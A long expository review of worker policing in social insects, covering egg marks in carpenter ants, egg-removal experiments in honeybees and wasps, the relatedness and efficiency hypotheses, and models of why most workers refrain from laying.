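Researchers know much more about the mark in the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. According to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, queens in large colonies coat their eggs with a blend of hydrocarbons like the one on their own bodies, including shorter-chained compounds that worker-laid eggs lack. Workers in these colonies destroy worker-laid eggs, but destroy fewer if researchers first coat the eggs with queen hydrocarbons. Queen-laid eggs also keep workers' ovaries inactive, even when the queen is absent.

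A young queen makes very little of this blend, so her eggs smell almost the same as worker-laid eggs. Workers in small new colonies eat neither kind. Policing begins as the colony grows and the queen's eggs become distinctive, although the workers' relatedness has not changed.

Oi and colleagues tested whether juvenile hormone in common wasp workers changes how much 3-methylnonacosane, the queen pheromone that also marks eggs, is on the eggs they lay. They treated 25 newly emerged workers from each of 13 colonies with the hormone mimic methoprene and another 25 with only the solvent. A week later, they placed the combs with the two groups' eggs side by side in the queenright part of the same colony for 24 hours.

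Eggs from methoprene-treated workers had more 3-methylnonacosane than those from untreated workers and were slightly more like queens' eggs overall. They were also removed less often. By the study's statistical model, workers in a typical colony removed about 11 per cent of them, compared with 28 per cent of untreated workers' eggs.

The better survival may not be due to the mark, though. By the same model, the treated workers also laid about 12 times as many eggs. If 100 or so workers can inspect or eat only a limited number of eggs in a day, they will remove a smaller share when the comb holds more eggs, whatever the eggs smell like. Visscher had suspected that honeybees remove eggs more slowly when researchers present many at once. A test with equal numbers of eggs would settle this. The extra laying is also evidence that the hormone raises workers' fertility, which the earlier studies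 of ovaries had left in doubt.

If one hormone controls egg-laying, egg marks and body scent, a worker that disguised her eggs as queen-laid might also smell fertile, and other workers could attack her. Nobody yet knows whether common wasps police in this way.

### What ants learn and what they know already

Workers could respond to a mark on an egg innately or because they learn what eggs normally smell like. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, found evidence of both.

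The researchers first kept groups of workers from 44 large colonies with queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs for nine weeks. They then put ten eggs of one kind with 20 of these workers and counted the surviving eggs after 24 hours. In a second experiment, they used workers that had never encountered an egg. These workers emerged from pupae in mesh-lidded dishes and spent their first 60 days with one kind of egg or none.

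| Eggs given to the workers | Experienced workers: worker-laid eggs surviving | Experienced workers: queen-laid eggs surviving | Inexperienced workers: worker-laid eggs surviving | Inexperienced workers: queen-laid eggs surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen-laid | 24% | 75% | 65% | 93% |
| Worker-laid | 77% | 88% | 100% | 97% |
| None | 18% | 82% | 98% | 96% |

At the start, almost no worker-laid eggs survived with the experienced workers. Tolerance rose most in the groups that had lived with worker-laid eggs, so those workers had learned to accept them. The smaller rise in the other two groups may be partly an artefact. Moore and Liebig had excluded 16 colonies that did not discriminate strongly in the first test, so some of the colonies they kept had probably been unusually strict that day.

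The inexperienced workers accepted worker-laid eggs unless they had lived with queen-laid ones. An ant therefore seems to learn what eggs smell like from the first ones she meets, and to reject eggs that differ too much. Workers could also learn to accept the very different eggs of another species, *C. tortuganus*. Workers that had spent two weeks with these eggs left 80 per cent of them alive, compared with 35 per cent for workers that had lived with their own species' queen-laid eggs.

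Queen-laid eggs from large colonies survived well in every group. Moore and Liebig conclude that workers respond innately to the queen's mark and that this response overrides unfamiliarity. Their best evidence is that inexperienced workers accepted queen-laid eggs after living only with worker-laid ones. But these workers accepted nearly everything they were offered, and the researchers did not give them any other unfamiliar egg, so we do not know whether they would have rejected one.

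Workers from new colonies know only their own queen's weakly marked eggs, and they let just 12 per cent of *C. tortuganus* eggs survive. But earlier work showed that such workers accept the strongly marked eggs of established queens, even though these are also unfamiliar.

Moore and Liebig question whether egg-eating in this ant evolved as policing. Workers rarely lay while there is a fertile queen. Without one, they take about 60 days to start, and between 32 and 58 per cent of queenless groups laid nothing in 160 days. It is hard to see how selection could favour policing if there are no worker-laid eggs to police. Workers may instead destroy any unfamiliar eggs, much as they reject unfamiliar adults.

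This explanation is plausible for *C. floridanus*, but workers of its ancestral species may have laid more often, and policing could be left over from then. It is a poor explanation for honeybees, whose workers do lay in queenright colonies and accept unfamiliar eggs if a queen laid them.

### Two kinds of mistake

A worker inspecting eggs can mistakenly destroy a queen-laid one or spare a worker-laid one. If the marks on the two kinds of egg overlap, a stricter rule for accepting eggs leads workers to destroy more worker-laid eggs but also more queen-laid ones.

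*Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* measured how often honeybee workers mistakenly remove queen-laid eggs, using eggs left where the queen laid them. Over two days, workers removed 9.6 per cent of the queen-laid eggs in male cells and 4.1 per cent of those in worker cells. The queen soon laid new eggs in most of the emptied cells, including 85 per cent of the male ones.

The best rule for destroying eggs depends on how common worker-laid eggs are. A strict rule that destroys 99 per cent of worker-laid eggs and 10 per cent of queen-laid ones, which is close to what honeybees do, makes fewer mistakes when worker-laid eggs are common. When they are rare, a more lenient rule works better, such as a hypothetical one that destroys 90 per cent of worker-laid eggs and 2 per cent of queen-laid ones.

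Suppose the queen refills 85 per cent of emptied cells. In a colony with ten fathers, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to a brother and 0.15 to another worker's son, so an emptied cell is worth 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 to her. If she mistakenly spares a worker-laid egg, she forgoes a gain of 0.2125 − 0.15 = 0.0625. If she mistakenly destroys a queen-laid egg, she loses 0.25 − 0.2125 = 0.0375.

| Share of eggs laid by workers | Rule | Worker-laid eggs destroyed | Queen-laid eggs destroyed | Net gain |
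|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Lenient | 63 | 19 | 3.2 |
| 7% | Strict | 69 | 93 | 0.8 |
| 50% | Lenient | 450 | 10 | 27.8 |
| 50% | Strict | 495 | 50 | 29.1 |

When workers lay 7 per cent of the eggs, the strict rule catches only six more worker-laid eggs and destroys 74 more queen-laid eggs. With these values, the strict rule is worthwhile only if workers lay more than about 35 per cent of the eggs. Châline (2004), in *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, similarly suggests that weaker policing in worker cells, where workers rarely lay, may avoid mistaken removals.

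Honeybees nevertheless follow something closer to the strict rule in male cells. The marks on queen-laid and worker-laid eggs may overlap too much for the lenient rule to be possible. The share of worker-laid eggs also depends on which rule the bees follow. The lenient rule would spare ten times as many worker-laid eggs, so more workers would gain by laying, and the strict rule could then become the better one.

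## Why workers destroy each other's eggs

A worker who eats another worker's egg gains no offspring by doing so, unless she then lays in the empty cell herself. Most explanations of why workers destroy these eggs rest on one of two hypotheses. According to the relatedness hypothesis, the male raised in place of the destroyed egg is, on average, more closely related to her. According to the efficiency hypothesis, worker reproduction harms the colony so much that workers gain by preventing it, even if they lose closer relatives.

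### The relatedness hypothesis

A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half her average relatedness to the other workers. With *k* fathers who each sired an equal share of the workers, that comes to

(0.25 + 0.5/*k*)/2 = 0.125 + 0.25/*k*

A worker's relatedness to a brother is 0.25. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons falls as the number of fathers in the colony (*k*) rises, and it equals 0.25 at *k* = 2, so relatedness alone favours policing only when there are more than two fathers. In a honeybee colony with ten fathers, her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.15, so she gains 0.10 in relatedness whenever a brother grows up in place of one of them.

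A worker who could recognize her full sisters' eggs would do better to spare them and eat other workers' eggs. But workers seem unable to identify their full sisters, so policing depends on their average relatedness to workers' eggs, and they only need to tell those eggs from the queen's.

Starr suggested in 1984 that workers should stop each other from reproducing under these conditions, and Ratnieks turned the idea into a genetic model in 1988. The threshold of two fathers applies to colonies with one queen. It is lower when several related queens share the nest, as Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001) point out in *Inclusive fitness theory*.

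### The efficiency hypothesis

If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 0.375 to another worker's son and 0.25 to a brother. Replacing the worker's son with a brother lowers relatedness by 0.125, so relatedness alone favors leaving the worker-laid egg. But destroying it can still be favored if rearing it would lower the colony's output. A new queen is the worker's full sister, with a relatedness of 0.75, so policing is favored when rearing each worker's son reduces the colony's output by more than 0.125/0.75, or one-sixth, of a new queen.

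With *k* fathers, the cost per worker's son has to exceed 0.25/*k* − 0.125, which falls quickly as *k* rises.

| Fathers | Another worker's son | Queen's son | Cost above which policing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 (one-sixth of a new queen) |
| 1.5 | 0.292 | 0.25 | 0.042 (about one-fourteenth) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Any cost at all |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | None needed, since policing already gains 0.10 |

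These fractions assume that queens lay nearly all the male eggs. Where workers lay nearly all of them, a male's value relative to a queen's doubles, and the cost at *k* = 1 has to exceed one-third of a new queen.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, list several ways in which worker reproduction could harm the colony. Laying workers spend time fighting over rank and laying eggs when they could be foraging or tending brood. The colony may end up with more male larvae than it can feed. Workers that cannot tell the sex of an egg may also replace the queen's female eggs with their own male ones by mistake.

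Egg-eating cannot recover all of these losses. If a worker has spent the day laying instead of foraging, the colony has lost that work even if another worker eats her egg. Eating the egg saves only what the colony would use to rear it, such as food for a surplus male or a cell that could have held a future queen. Attacking the laying worker may recover more, because it can push her back to work. Over many generations, egg-eating also makes laying less worthwhile.

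Workers may also benefit from eating each other's eggs if the queen has mated only once. They are then three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, so they gain by shifting the colony's effort towards females. In most species, unmated workers lay only male eggs, so a worker who eats one removes a male before the colony has spent food on him.

The Cape honeybee helps separate the effect of efficiency on policing from that of relatedness. Its workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into daughters with nearly the same genes as their mother. Other workers are on average about as closely related to these daughters as to the queen's, so they gain no relatedness by replacing one with the other. Cape workers police anyway, and Ratnieks and colleagues took this as a sign that policing raises the colony's productivity. They cited work that was then unpublished, and they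 had no measurement of productivity.

### Testing for policing in honeybees and wasps

Honeybees were the obvious species in which to look for policing, because their queens mate so often. In *Worker policing in the honeybee*, published a year after the genetic model, Ratnieks and Visscher compared how workers treated worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies and male eggs laid by queens. They put both kinds in male-sized cells, behind a grille that let workers through but kept the queen from eating the eggs or adding her own. The workers discriminated strongly against the worker-laid eggs. They could not have been choosing by sex, because both kinds were male.

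The result is impressive partly because Ratnieks published the model that predicted it before anyone had reported workers policing each other in this way.

Foster and Ratnieks later used the same method on the common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*. After one hour, 106 of 120 queen-laid eggs remained, compared with 4 of 120 worker-laid eggs. After 16 hours, 80 queen-laid eggs and no worker-laid eggs remained. The wasps removed worker-laid eggs even faster than honeybees do.

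These results do not distinguish between the two hypotheses. Both predict policing in honeybees. Common wasp queens have an effective number of mates (the number after correcting for unequal shares of paternity) of about 1.9, and at that number policing would be worthwhile if worker reproduction harmed the colony even slightly.

The European hornet, *Vespa crabro*, is a more informative case because its queens' effective number of mates is only about 1.1. After 16 hours in colonies with a queen, only 1 of 79 worker-laid eggs remained, compared with 46 of 72 queen-laid eggs, although relatedness alone should lead hornet workers to spare each other's eggs. By the formula above, selection would favour this policing only if each son of a worker reduced the colony's output of new queens by more than about one-seventh of a queen. Nobody had measured that reduction, and Ratnieks and colleagues said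 they had little idea why hornets differed from other wasps with similar colonies.

Hornet workers do the reverse once their queen has gone. In queenless colonies, 36 of 44 worker-laid eggs survived for 16 hours, compared with 20 of 41 queen-laid eggs. Hornet colonies do not replace a dead queen with one of her daughters, so a queen-laid egg in a queenless nest can only come from an unrelated intruder, and the workers gain by eating it. This explanation fits the relatedness hypothesis well, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the result.

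### Two comparisons across species

If relatedness drives policing, workers should produce few males in species whose queens mate many times and most of the males in species whose queens mate once. Hammond and Keller tested this in 50 species: 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. They used only queenright colonies of species for which genetic markers had identified the males' mothers. For each species they calculated workers' relatedness to other workers' sons minus their relatedness to the queen's sons. The difference is +0.125 for a colony with one father and −0.10 for a colony with ten.

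Closely related species tend to be alike, so several honeybee species that all police are not independent pieces of evidence. Hammond and Keller therefore analysed the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree.

Hammond and Keller found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons (p = 0.13), and the trend was the opposite of the one predicted. Colony size made no significant difference either. Workers produced less than 10 per cent of the males in 72 per cent of the species, and more than half of the males in only 10 per cent of the species. Hammond and Keller concluded that relatedness could not be the general explanation and that the harm worker reproduction does to the colony probably mattered more.

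Two years later, Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a larger comparison that reached the opposite result. According to the summary in their 2008 review, worker policing was more common among the 48 species studied where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. In the 90 species with data on the parentage of males, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14 per cent of males where workers were closer to the queen's sons and 14 per cent in the others. According to the University of Sussex, the chance of such a pattern arising if relatedness made no difference is about one in ten billion. The result also held when the researchers allowed for the evolutionary relationships between the species.

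Much of the disagreement comes from the make-up of the smaller sample. In 43 of Hammond and Keller's 50 species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons, leaving only seven species in which they were not. Species in the same group also tend to be closely related to each other. When Hammond and Keller compared the two groups directly, they had only three independent contrasts, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

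The main test had more data but suited the hypothesis less well, because it was designed to detect a steady trend in which workers produce more males the more closely they are related to each other's sons. The relatedness hypothesis predicts something closer to a switch at two fathers per colony. Workers in a species with three fathers per colony and in one with ten should both police, although the gain per egg is larger in the second.

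Even in the larger comparison, however, the simple version of the relatedness hypothesis fails. Where workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, relatedness alone predicts that workers should produce most of the males, but they produce only 14 per cent. Hammond and Keller had made the same point about their own sample, in which workers produced less than 10 per cent of the males in 30 of the 43 species where relatedness predicted worker production. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that relatedness leaves much of the variation unexplained, and Hammond and Keller accept that it may act together with costs. The evidence fits a combination of the two. Relatedness explains why workers' sons are almost absent when queens mate many times, but other factors have to explain why they are so scarce when queens mate once.

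Both comparisons of male parentage have the same limit as Visscher's honeybee count, since the parentage of adult males does not reveal who prevented workers from having more sons. Direct observations of policing avoid this problem but may be a biased sample. Hammond and Keller suspected that most known examples came from species with multiply mated queens because the hypothesis had led researchers to look in those species.

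### The dispute over Saxon wasps

Comparing colonies within one species avoids many of the problems with comparing different species. In the Saxon wasp, *Dolichovespula saxonica*, some queens mate once and others two or three times, but the colonies are otherwise much alike. If workers respond to relatedness in their own colony, they should police only where the queen has mated several times.

Foster and Ratnieks (2000) argued in *Facultative worker policing in a wasp* that workers destroy each other's eggs when the queen has mated with several males. In nine British colonies, the share of males that were workers' sons was lower where the queen had more mates. They watched four of these colonies in glass-sided nest boxes. In the colony with one father, workers' sons made up the same share of the eggs as of the adult males. In the three colonies with several fathers, the share fell significantly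 between egg and adult, as it would if workers were eating each other's eggs.

For some years this was the strongest evidence that workers adjust their policing to relatedness. But Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, suspected that nine colonies were too few and that the colonies might have differed in age. They collected 23 nests in Denmark, 11 of which still had a queen, and tested the parentage of 19 to 54 males from each of those 11. They measured a nest's stage by comparing the area of its combs with the area expected in the finished nest.

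The share of males that were workers' sons was not significantly linked to the number of fathers, but it rose steeply at later stages of the nest. The table lists the three colonies with one father and three of the five colonies with nearly three fathers.

| Effective number of fathers | Stage of nest (1 = finished) | Males that were workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.51 | 0% |
| 1.00 | 0.64 | 0% |
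| 1.00 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 2.75 | 0.63 | 4% |
| 2.84 | 0.71 | 37% |
| 2.95 | 1.00 | 64% |

The share of males that were workers' sons also varied within the nest, from 57 per cent in the small-celled comb, where the colony mainly rears workers, to 10 per cent in the large-celled combs, where it rears new queens. The queen may spend more time on the large cells, or workers may gain less by laying where their sons compete with future queens. A sample with an uneven mix of combs or stages could therefore produce a false link between relatedness and the share of workers' sons.

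The Danish wasps still policed. Bonckaert and colleagues estimated from the number of workers with active ovaries that workers laid 61 to 74 per cent of the male eggs. Only 33 per cent of the adult males were workers' sons, however, so more than half of the worker-laid eggs must have disappeared, however many mates the queen had.

Workers probably could not have told how many fathers their colony had. Bonckaert and colleagues analysed the cuticular hydrocarbons of 33 to 40 workers per colony and found that workers' scents were no more varied in colonies with several fathers than in colonies with one. In two of the eight colonies with several fathers, the researchers could not tell the different fathers' daughters apart by scent.

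The sample of eleven colonies was also small. It had a 0.96 probability of detecting a link as strong as the British one, but could easily have missed a weaker one. Pooling the two data sets gave 20 colonies and a correlation of almost exactly zero. The populations may really differ, though, a possibility Bonckaert and colleagues leave open.

The Saxon wasp may have been a poor test of the relatedness explanation. British colonies with several fathers averaged only 1.74 effective fathers, so a worker's relatedness was 0.27 to another worker's son and 0.25 to a brother. On relatedness alone, these workers should still have left each other's eggs in place. In Denmark the corresponding figure was 2.08 fathers, so workers had almost nothing to gain or lose by replacing each other's sons with brothers.

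### An ant that starts policing as its colony grows

Workers of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* police only in large colonies. Relatedness does not explain this either, because their queens mate once and relatedness is the same at every colony size. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* followed 15 colonies as they grew and measured how many eggs survived 24 hours with the workers. In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived. In colonies of more than 1,000, the median was zero. Nearly all of the home queen's eggs survived at both sizes.

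The efficiency hypothesis does not obviously predict this pattern either. A small colony needs every worker and is more likely to die, so worker reproduction should harm it the most, and policing should be strictest there. The researchers argue that the harm is so great that no worker would gain by laying, so there is nothing to police. They found no males and no workers with developed ovaries in small colonies.

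Workers in small colonies may also tolerate all eggs to avoid eating the young queen's weakly marked ones. Both explanations could be true. Poor senses do not explain the tolerance. Workers from small colonies attacked foreign workers in 29 of 30 trials and never attacked nestmates, although scents differ less between colonies than marks differ between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs.

In the Danish Saxon wasps, the estimated share of worker-laid eggs that disappeared was highest in the youngest nests and fell as the season went on. Unlike the young ant colonies, these nests already contained worker-laid eggs that could be destroyed. If the estimates are right, they fit the prediction that policing is strictest while the colony still needs its workers' labour to grow. But Bonckaert and colleagues could not rule out that laying workers produced fewer eggs early on, which would make policing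 look stricter than it was.

### When the queen eats the eggs

A queen always does better to replace a worker's son with her own, so she gains by policing no matter how many males she has mated with. But she has difficulty reaching the eggs, and biologists know of queen policing only in species with small colonies.

Colonies of the tree wasp, *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, are small enough for both queen and worker policing. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, moved nests from bird boxes into observation boxes and filmed eight of them from below with infrared cameras. Each colony had 37 to 184 workers. The researchers cleared one comb of its brood so that they could see which wasp laid each new egg and which ate it, then recorded each colony for 16 hours in total. Unlike the removal tests, this method needed no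 eggs from queenless colonies.

Queens laid 222 eggs and workers 237, and the researchers estimated that workers laid about half of the male eggs in an average colony. Half of the worker-laid eggs disappeared within 40 minutes. Within 16 hours, 91 per cent of them had gone, compared with 4 per cent of the queen-laid eggs. Earlier genetic work had found that only about 10 per cent of adult males in this species are workers' sons.

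Averaged across colonies, the queen ate about half of the destroyed worker-laid eggs and the workers ate the rest. The queen's share varied widely, from 93 per cent in a colony of 75 workers to 23 per cent in one of 184 and 10 per cent in one of 143. With the eggs from all colonies pooled, the queens' share was about 30 per cent, because most of the worker-laid eggs were in the two colonies where the queen did little of the policing. Colony size did not fully explain the variation, since the queen of a colony of 160 workers ate 60 per cent.

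Wasps also attacked workers while they were laying, grasping them and trying to sting them or push them off the cell. Out of 299 attempts to lay, other workers stopped 43 and the queen stopped 19. These queens did a large part of the policing among a hundred or so workers, although Hammond and Keller had doubted that aggression by queens could suppress workers except in species with very few of them.

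Unlike the queens' behaviour, the workers' needs a special explanation. Tree wasp queens have an effective number of mates of about 1.15, so a worker is more closely related to another worker's son (0.34) than to a brother (0.25). Efficiency or a bias towards females could still favour policing, but Wenseleers and colleagues also raised a more selfish possibility. Empty cells are scarce in a wasp nest, and a worker who eats an egg can use the cell for her own son. She is related to him by 0.5, more than to any brother or nephew, so this would benefit her however often the queen had mated. In five cases, a worker who attacked another for laying had just laid an egg herself.

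They called this "corrupt worker policing", after police officers who abuse their authority for personal gain. Five attacks are not enough to show that it explains the egg-eating in general. To find out, researchers would have to mark individual workers and record whether those that eat eggs then lay in the emptied cells.

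## How policing makes most workers stop trying to lay

In a honeybee colony with a queen, hardly any workers try to lay, even though eating a worker's egg does not stop her from laying another. Ratnieks suggested in 1988 that policing could explain this restraint as well as the disappearance of workers' eggs. If other workers eat nearly all of a worker's eggs, she gives up useful work and gets almost no sons in return. Selection then favours workers that never activate their ovaries. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, named this evolved restraint acquiescence. A worker only has to inherit a tendency not to lay while there is a queen, without learning that her eggs would be eaten.

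### What a worker gains and loses by laying

The argument works only if laying reduces the colony's productivity. In queenless nests of the prairie yellowjacket, *Vespula atropilosa*, observers never saw laying workers forage or build the nest's outer covering, and these workers rarely fed larvae. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) also cites three wasp species in which queenless colonies with laying workers were 50 to 75 per cent as productive as colonies of the same size with a queen, though some of that shortfall may come from losing the queen.

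Suppose that no worker in a queenright colony lays, and one starts to. Laying pays her if

(*S*/*q*) × (0.5 − 0.25) > (1/*n*) × (0.25 + *r*)

Here *S* is the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs, *q* is the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one a laying worker lays, *n* is the number of workers, and *r* is the relatedness between workers. On the left, the worker replaces a fraction *S*/*q* of the queen's sons (related to her by 0.25) with her own (0.5). On the right, the colony loses one worker's labour, which reduces its output of males (related to her by 0.25) and new queens (*r*) by a fraction 1/*n*.

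*When Resistance Is Useless* gives values for a European hornet colony with 400 workers related by 0.67 and a queen that lays 2.5 times as many male eggs as a laying worker. If the colony destroys 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs, *S* is 0.02. The gain from laying is (0.02/2.5) × 0.25 = 0.002 and the loss is 0.92/400 = 0.0023, so a worker does better not to lay. If every egg survived, the gain would be 0.1, more than 40 times the loss. The break-even point is 97.7 per cent removal, and the rate estimated from removal tests on hornets is about 98 per cent.

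Removing the same 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs is not enough to stop workers gaining by laying in a honeybee colony. With 35,000 workers related by 0.3 and a queen that lays 25 times as many male eggs as a laying worker, the gain from laying is 0.0002 and the loss is about 0.000016, so the gain is nearly 13 times the loss. The loss is small because one bee does only a tiny part of the work in such a large colony. Removal would have to exceed 99.8 per cent before no worker gained by laying.

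### How many workers should lay

The inequality shows whether a first worker should lay, but not how many others should join her. As more workers lay, each layer's share of the males shrinks and fewer workers are left to raise them. Wenseleers and colleagues looked for the evolutionarily stable strategy, a behaviour that no slightly different behaviour can outdo once nearly every individual has it. Here it is the proportion of laying workers at which a worker gains nothing by becoming slightly more or less likely to lay.

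Ratnieks and Wenseleers consider a large colony without policing, where thousands of laying workers would produce far more male eggs than the queen, so nearly all males would be workers' sons. Relatedness to males is then no longer halved. A worker's own son counts 1 to her, and another worker's son counts *r*, the same as a sister.

Suppose *e* workers lay and *w* workers do not. A worker who switches to laying becomes the mother of about 1/*e* of the males, and each of them is worth 1 to her instead of *r*, so she gains (1 − *r*)/*e*. The colony loses 1/*w* of its labour, and with it that fraction of its males and new queens, at a cost of 2*r*/*w*. The gain equals the cost when the share of workers that lay is

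(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

That share is 14 per cent if the queen has mated once, 33 per cent if she has mated twice and 54 per cent if she has mated ten times, as in honeybees. A queenless colony that raises only a last batch of males has no new queens to lose, so the loss falls to *r*/*w* and the share rises to 1 − *r*, or 25, 50 and 70 per cent for the same three cases.

The full model of Wenseleers and colleagues adds policing, colony size and the queen's own eggs. It also allows for different costs of laying. If a share *z* of the workers lay, the colony's output is (1 − *z*)<sup>*k*</sup> of what it would be if none did. With *k* = 1, as in the figures above, each laying worker costs the colony exactly one worker's labour. With a larger *k*, the first few laying workers do more damage. A worker who lays with probability *y* then has

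(1 − *z*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *yS*/(*nzS* + *q*)

sons, as a share of all the males that the colony could raise. The fraction is her surviving eggs divided by everyone's, including the queen's. When Wenseleers and colleagues solved for the stable share, it fell as policing became more effective. Fewer workers should also lay when they are more closely related, when the colony is small and when the queen lays many male eggs.

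### Predicted and observed shares

The observed shares in the table come from dissections that Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compiled in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*. A worker counted as laying if her largest egg cell was at least half the size of a mature egg. The predictions use the two formulas above with the relatedness measured in each species.

| Species | Relatedness between workers | Queenright, predicted without policing | Queenright, observed | Queenless, predicted | Queenless, observed |
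|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 54% | 0.07% | 70% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 32% | 1.0% | 49% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 19% | 2.8% | 32% | 12% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 14% | 32% | 25% | 26% |

In queenless colonies of the first three species, the model predicts roughly two to three times as many laying workers as there are. By comparison, its prediction without policing for queenright honeybees is nearly 800 times too high.

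Queenless colonies have more laying workers than they need. A honeybee worker can lay about ten eggs a day, so five laying workers could supply a colony that raises 50 males a day. Instead, so many workers lay that cells often hold several eggs, though only one male can grow up in each.

In 2004 Wenseleers and colleagues cited figures showing that 14 per cent of paper wasp workers lay eggs in colonies with a queen and 25 per cent in colonies without one, exactly what the model predicts when nobody polices. The later figure for colonies with a queen is 32 per cent, more than twice the prediction, even though the queen and workers destroy some of the eggs.

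The model also fits the honeybee poorly. Honeybee workers destroy about 98.4 per cent of worker-laid eggs, relative to queen-laid ones. With that figure and the honeybee values above, the full model still predicts that about half the workers lay. For the predicted share to fall to nearly zero, each laying worker would have to reduce the colony's labour by as much as the loss of about ten workers. Otherwise, something besides egg-eating must be stopping workers from laying. Workers also attack nestmates with active ovaries, which the model leaves out, and the queen's pheromone may suppress laying more than is in the workers' interest.

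### The comparison of ten species

If policing causes restraint, fewer workers should lay in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this on nine wasp species and the honeybee, the only species with data on egg removal, relatedness and the share of workers that lay. They measured policing either from egg-removal tests or from how much the share of males that were workers' sons fell between egg and adult. The two methods gave similar results where both could be used.

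Across ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). In the four species that destroyed at least 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs, 0.07 to 2.8 per cent of workers had active ovaries. In the other six, 5.7 to 32 per cent did.

More surprisingly, in queenright colonies, more workers laid in species whose workers were more closely related (correlation +0.82). If kinship were the immediate reason for not laying, the correlation would be negative, because a worker loses more by neglecting close relatives. But low relatedness also favours policing, which removes the benefit of laying. In these ten species, policing was more effective where relatedness was lower, though this correlation was weaker (−0.60).

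Policing of workers' eggs stops when the queen is gone, so queenless colonies should show the direct effect of kinship. In these colonies, fewer workers laid where relatedness was higher (a correlation of −0.79), the reverse of the pattern in colonies with a queen. About 36 per cent of queenless honeybee workers laid, compared with 8 to 14 per cent in four *Dolichovespula* wasps, whose workers are related by 0.62 to 0.71. The paper wasp was again an exception, with 26 per cent of workers laying despite the highest relatedness of all.

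Differences in workers' ability to lay can't easily explain the reversal, since the same species provided both sets of colonies. Wenseleers and Ratnieks also checked whether workers laid less in species where queens are much larger than workers. They found no relationship in queenless colonies. In queenright colonies the correlation was −0.60 and narrowly missed statistical significance, but with only ten species, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

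The sample is also narrow, because nine of the species belong to one wasp family. The results held when the researchers accounted for how the species are related, but that analysis had only nine independent contrasts. Causation could also run partly the other way. If few workers lay, the others have fewer eggs to find and may destroy a larger share of them, which would make policing look more effective.

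Losing the queen removes her pheromone and the prospect of raising more of her offspring, as well as policing. Wenseleers and colleagues argue that workers use the pheromone as information, because the number that lay before and after queen loss fits the workers' interests. The table shows that this fit is loose for honeybees, so the data do not rule out some suppression by the pheromone.

The stable-strategy method assumes that each mutation changes a worker's chance of laying only slightly. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* discusses models of mutations that make their carriers completely sterile. In these models, some mutations spread under both single and double mating, and others spread under neither. Relatedness may therefore have a less consistent effect on sterility than the formulas suggest.

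### How many males honeybee workers produce

The honeybee figures in this comparison may be too low. In Visscher's 1989 breeding experiment, 37 of 28,980 males were workers' sons, or 0.13 per cent. In *Cheaters sometimes prosper* (2013), Holmes, Oldroyd and colleagues reported 4.2 per cent overall and an average of 6.2 per cent during swarming, when colonies raise new queens. They sampled adult workers and male pupae from seven colonies and identified workers' sons by genotyping.

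Holmes and colleagues also found active ovaries in workers 100 times as often as researchers had assumed. If the assumed figure was the usual 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, between 1 and 10 per cent of workers in these colonies could lay. That is still far below 54 per cent, so the argument that something other than kinship restrains honeybee workers still holds. But the honeybee would no longer differ so sharply from the wasps, and its place in the comparison of ten species would change.

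The new estimate also raises doubts about how many worker-laid eggs policing removes. Visscher had estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs. If that held in the seven colonies, a final share of 4.2 per cent would mean that workers destroyed fewer than half of these eggs rather than 98 per cent. Either workers there laid far more than 7 per cent of male eggs, or many of their eggs escaped policing. Removal tests might miss such escapes because they mostly use eggs from queenless colonies. The higher share also weakens the numerical argument against the hygiene explanation, though not the experiment with eggs killed by carbon dioxide.

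A few subfamilies (groups of workers with the same father) produced far more of the workers' sons than their numbers would suggest. Holmes and colleagues argue that these workers benefit from their timing, because their sons mature while many colonies have young queens ready to mate. The 2004 model gives a son the same value all year and treats the workers in a colony as alike, so it cannot account for either pattern. Seven colonies are too few to establish a typical share for the species, but they show that the one-in-a-thousand figure does not hold everywhere or in every season.

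### Is the restraint voluntary?

Ratnieks and Wenseleers call altruism voluntary if selection would favour it without coercion, and enforced if selection favours it in a group where coercion occurs. A colony can have both. The model predicts that 46% of honeybee workers would not lay even without policing, and policing would have to explain why most of the other 54% don't lay. For a species whose queen mates once, the corresponding figures are 86% and 14%.

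Policing does not act directly on a worker who never activates her ovaries, since nobody eats her eggs or attacks her. If her nestmates stopped policing, she would presumably still not lay, because she responds to the queen's presence and not to whether her eggs would survive. The restraint would disappear only over generations, as workers that did lay left more descendants. It is therefore reasonable to call her restraint voluntary when describing how it works now, but misleading when explaining how it evolved, because it evolved through deterrence.

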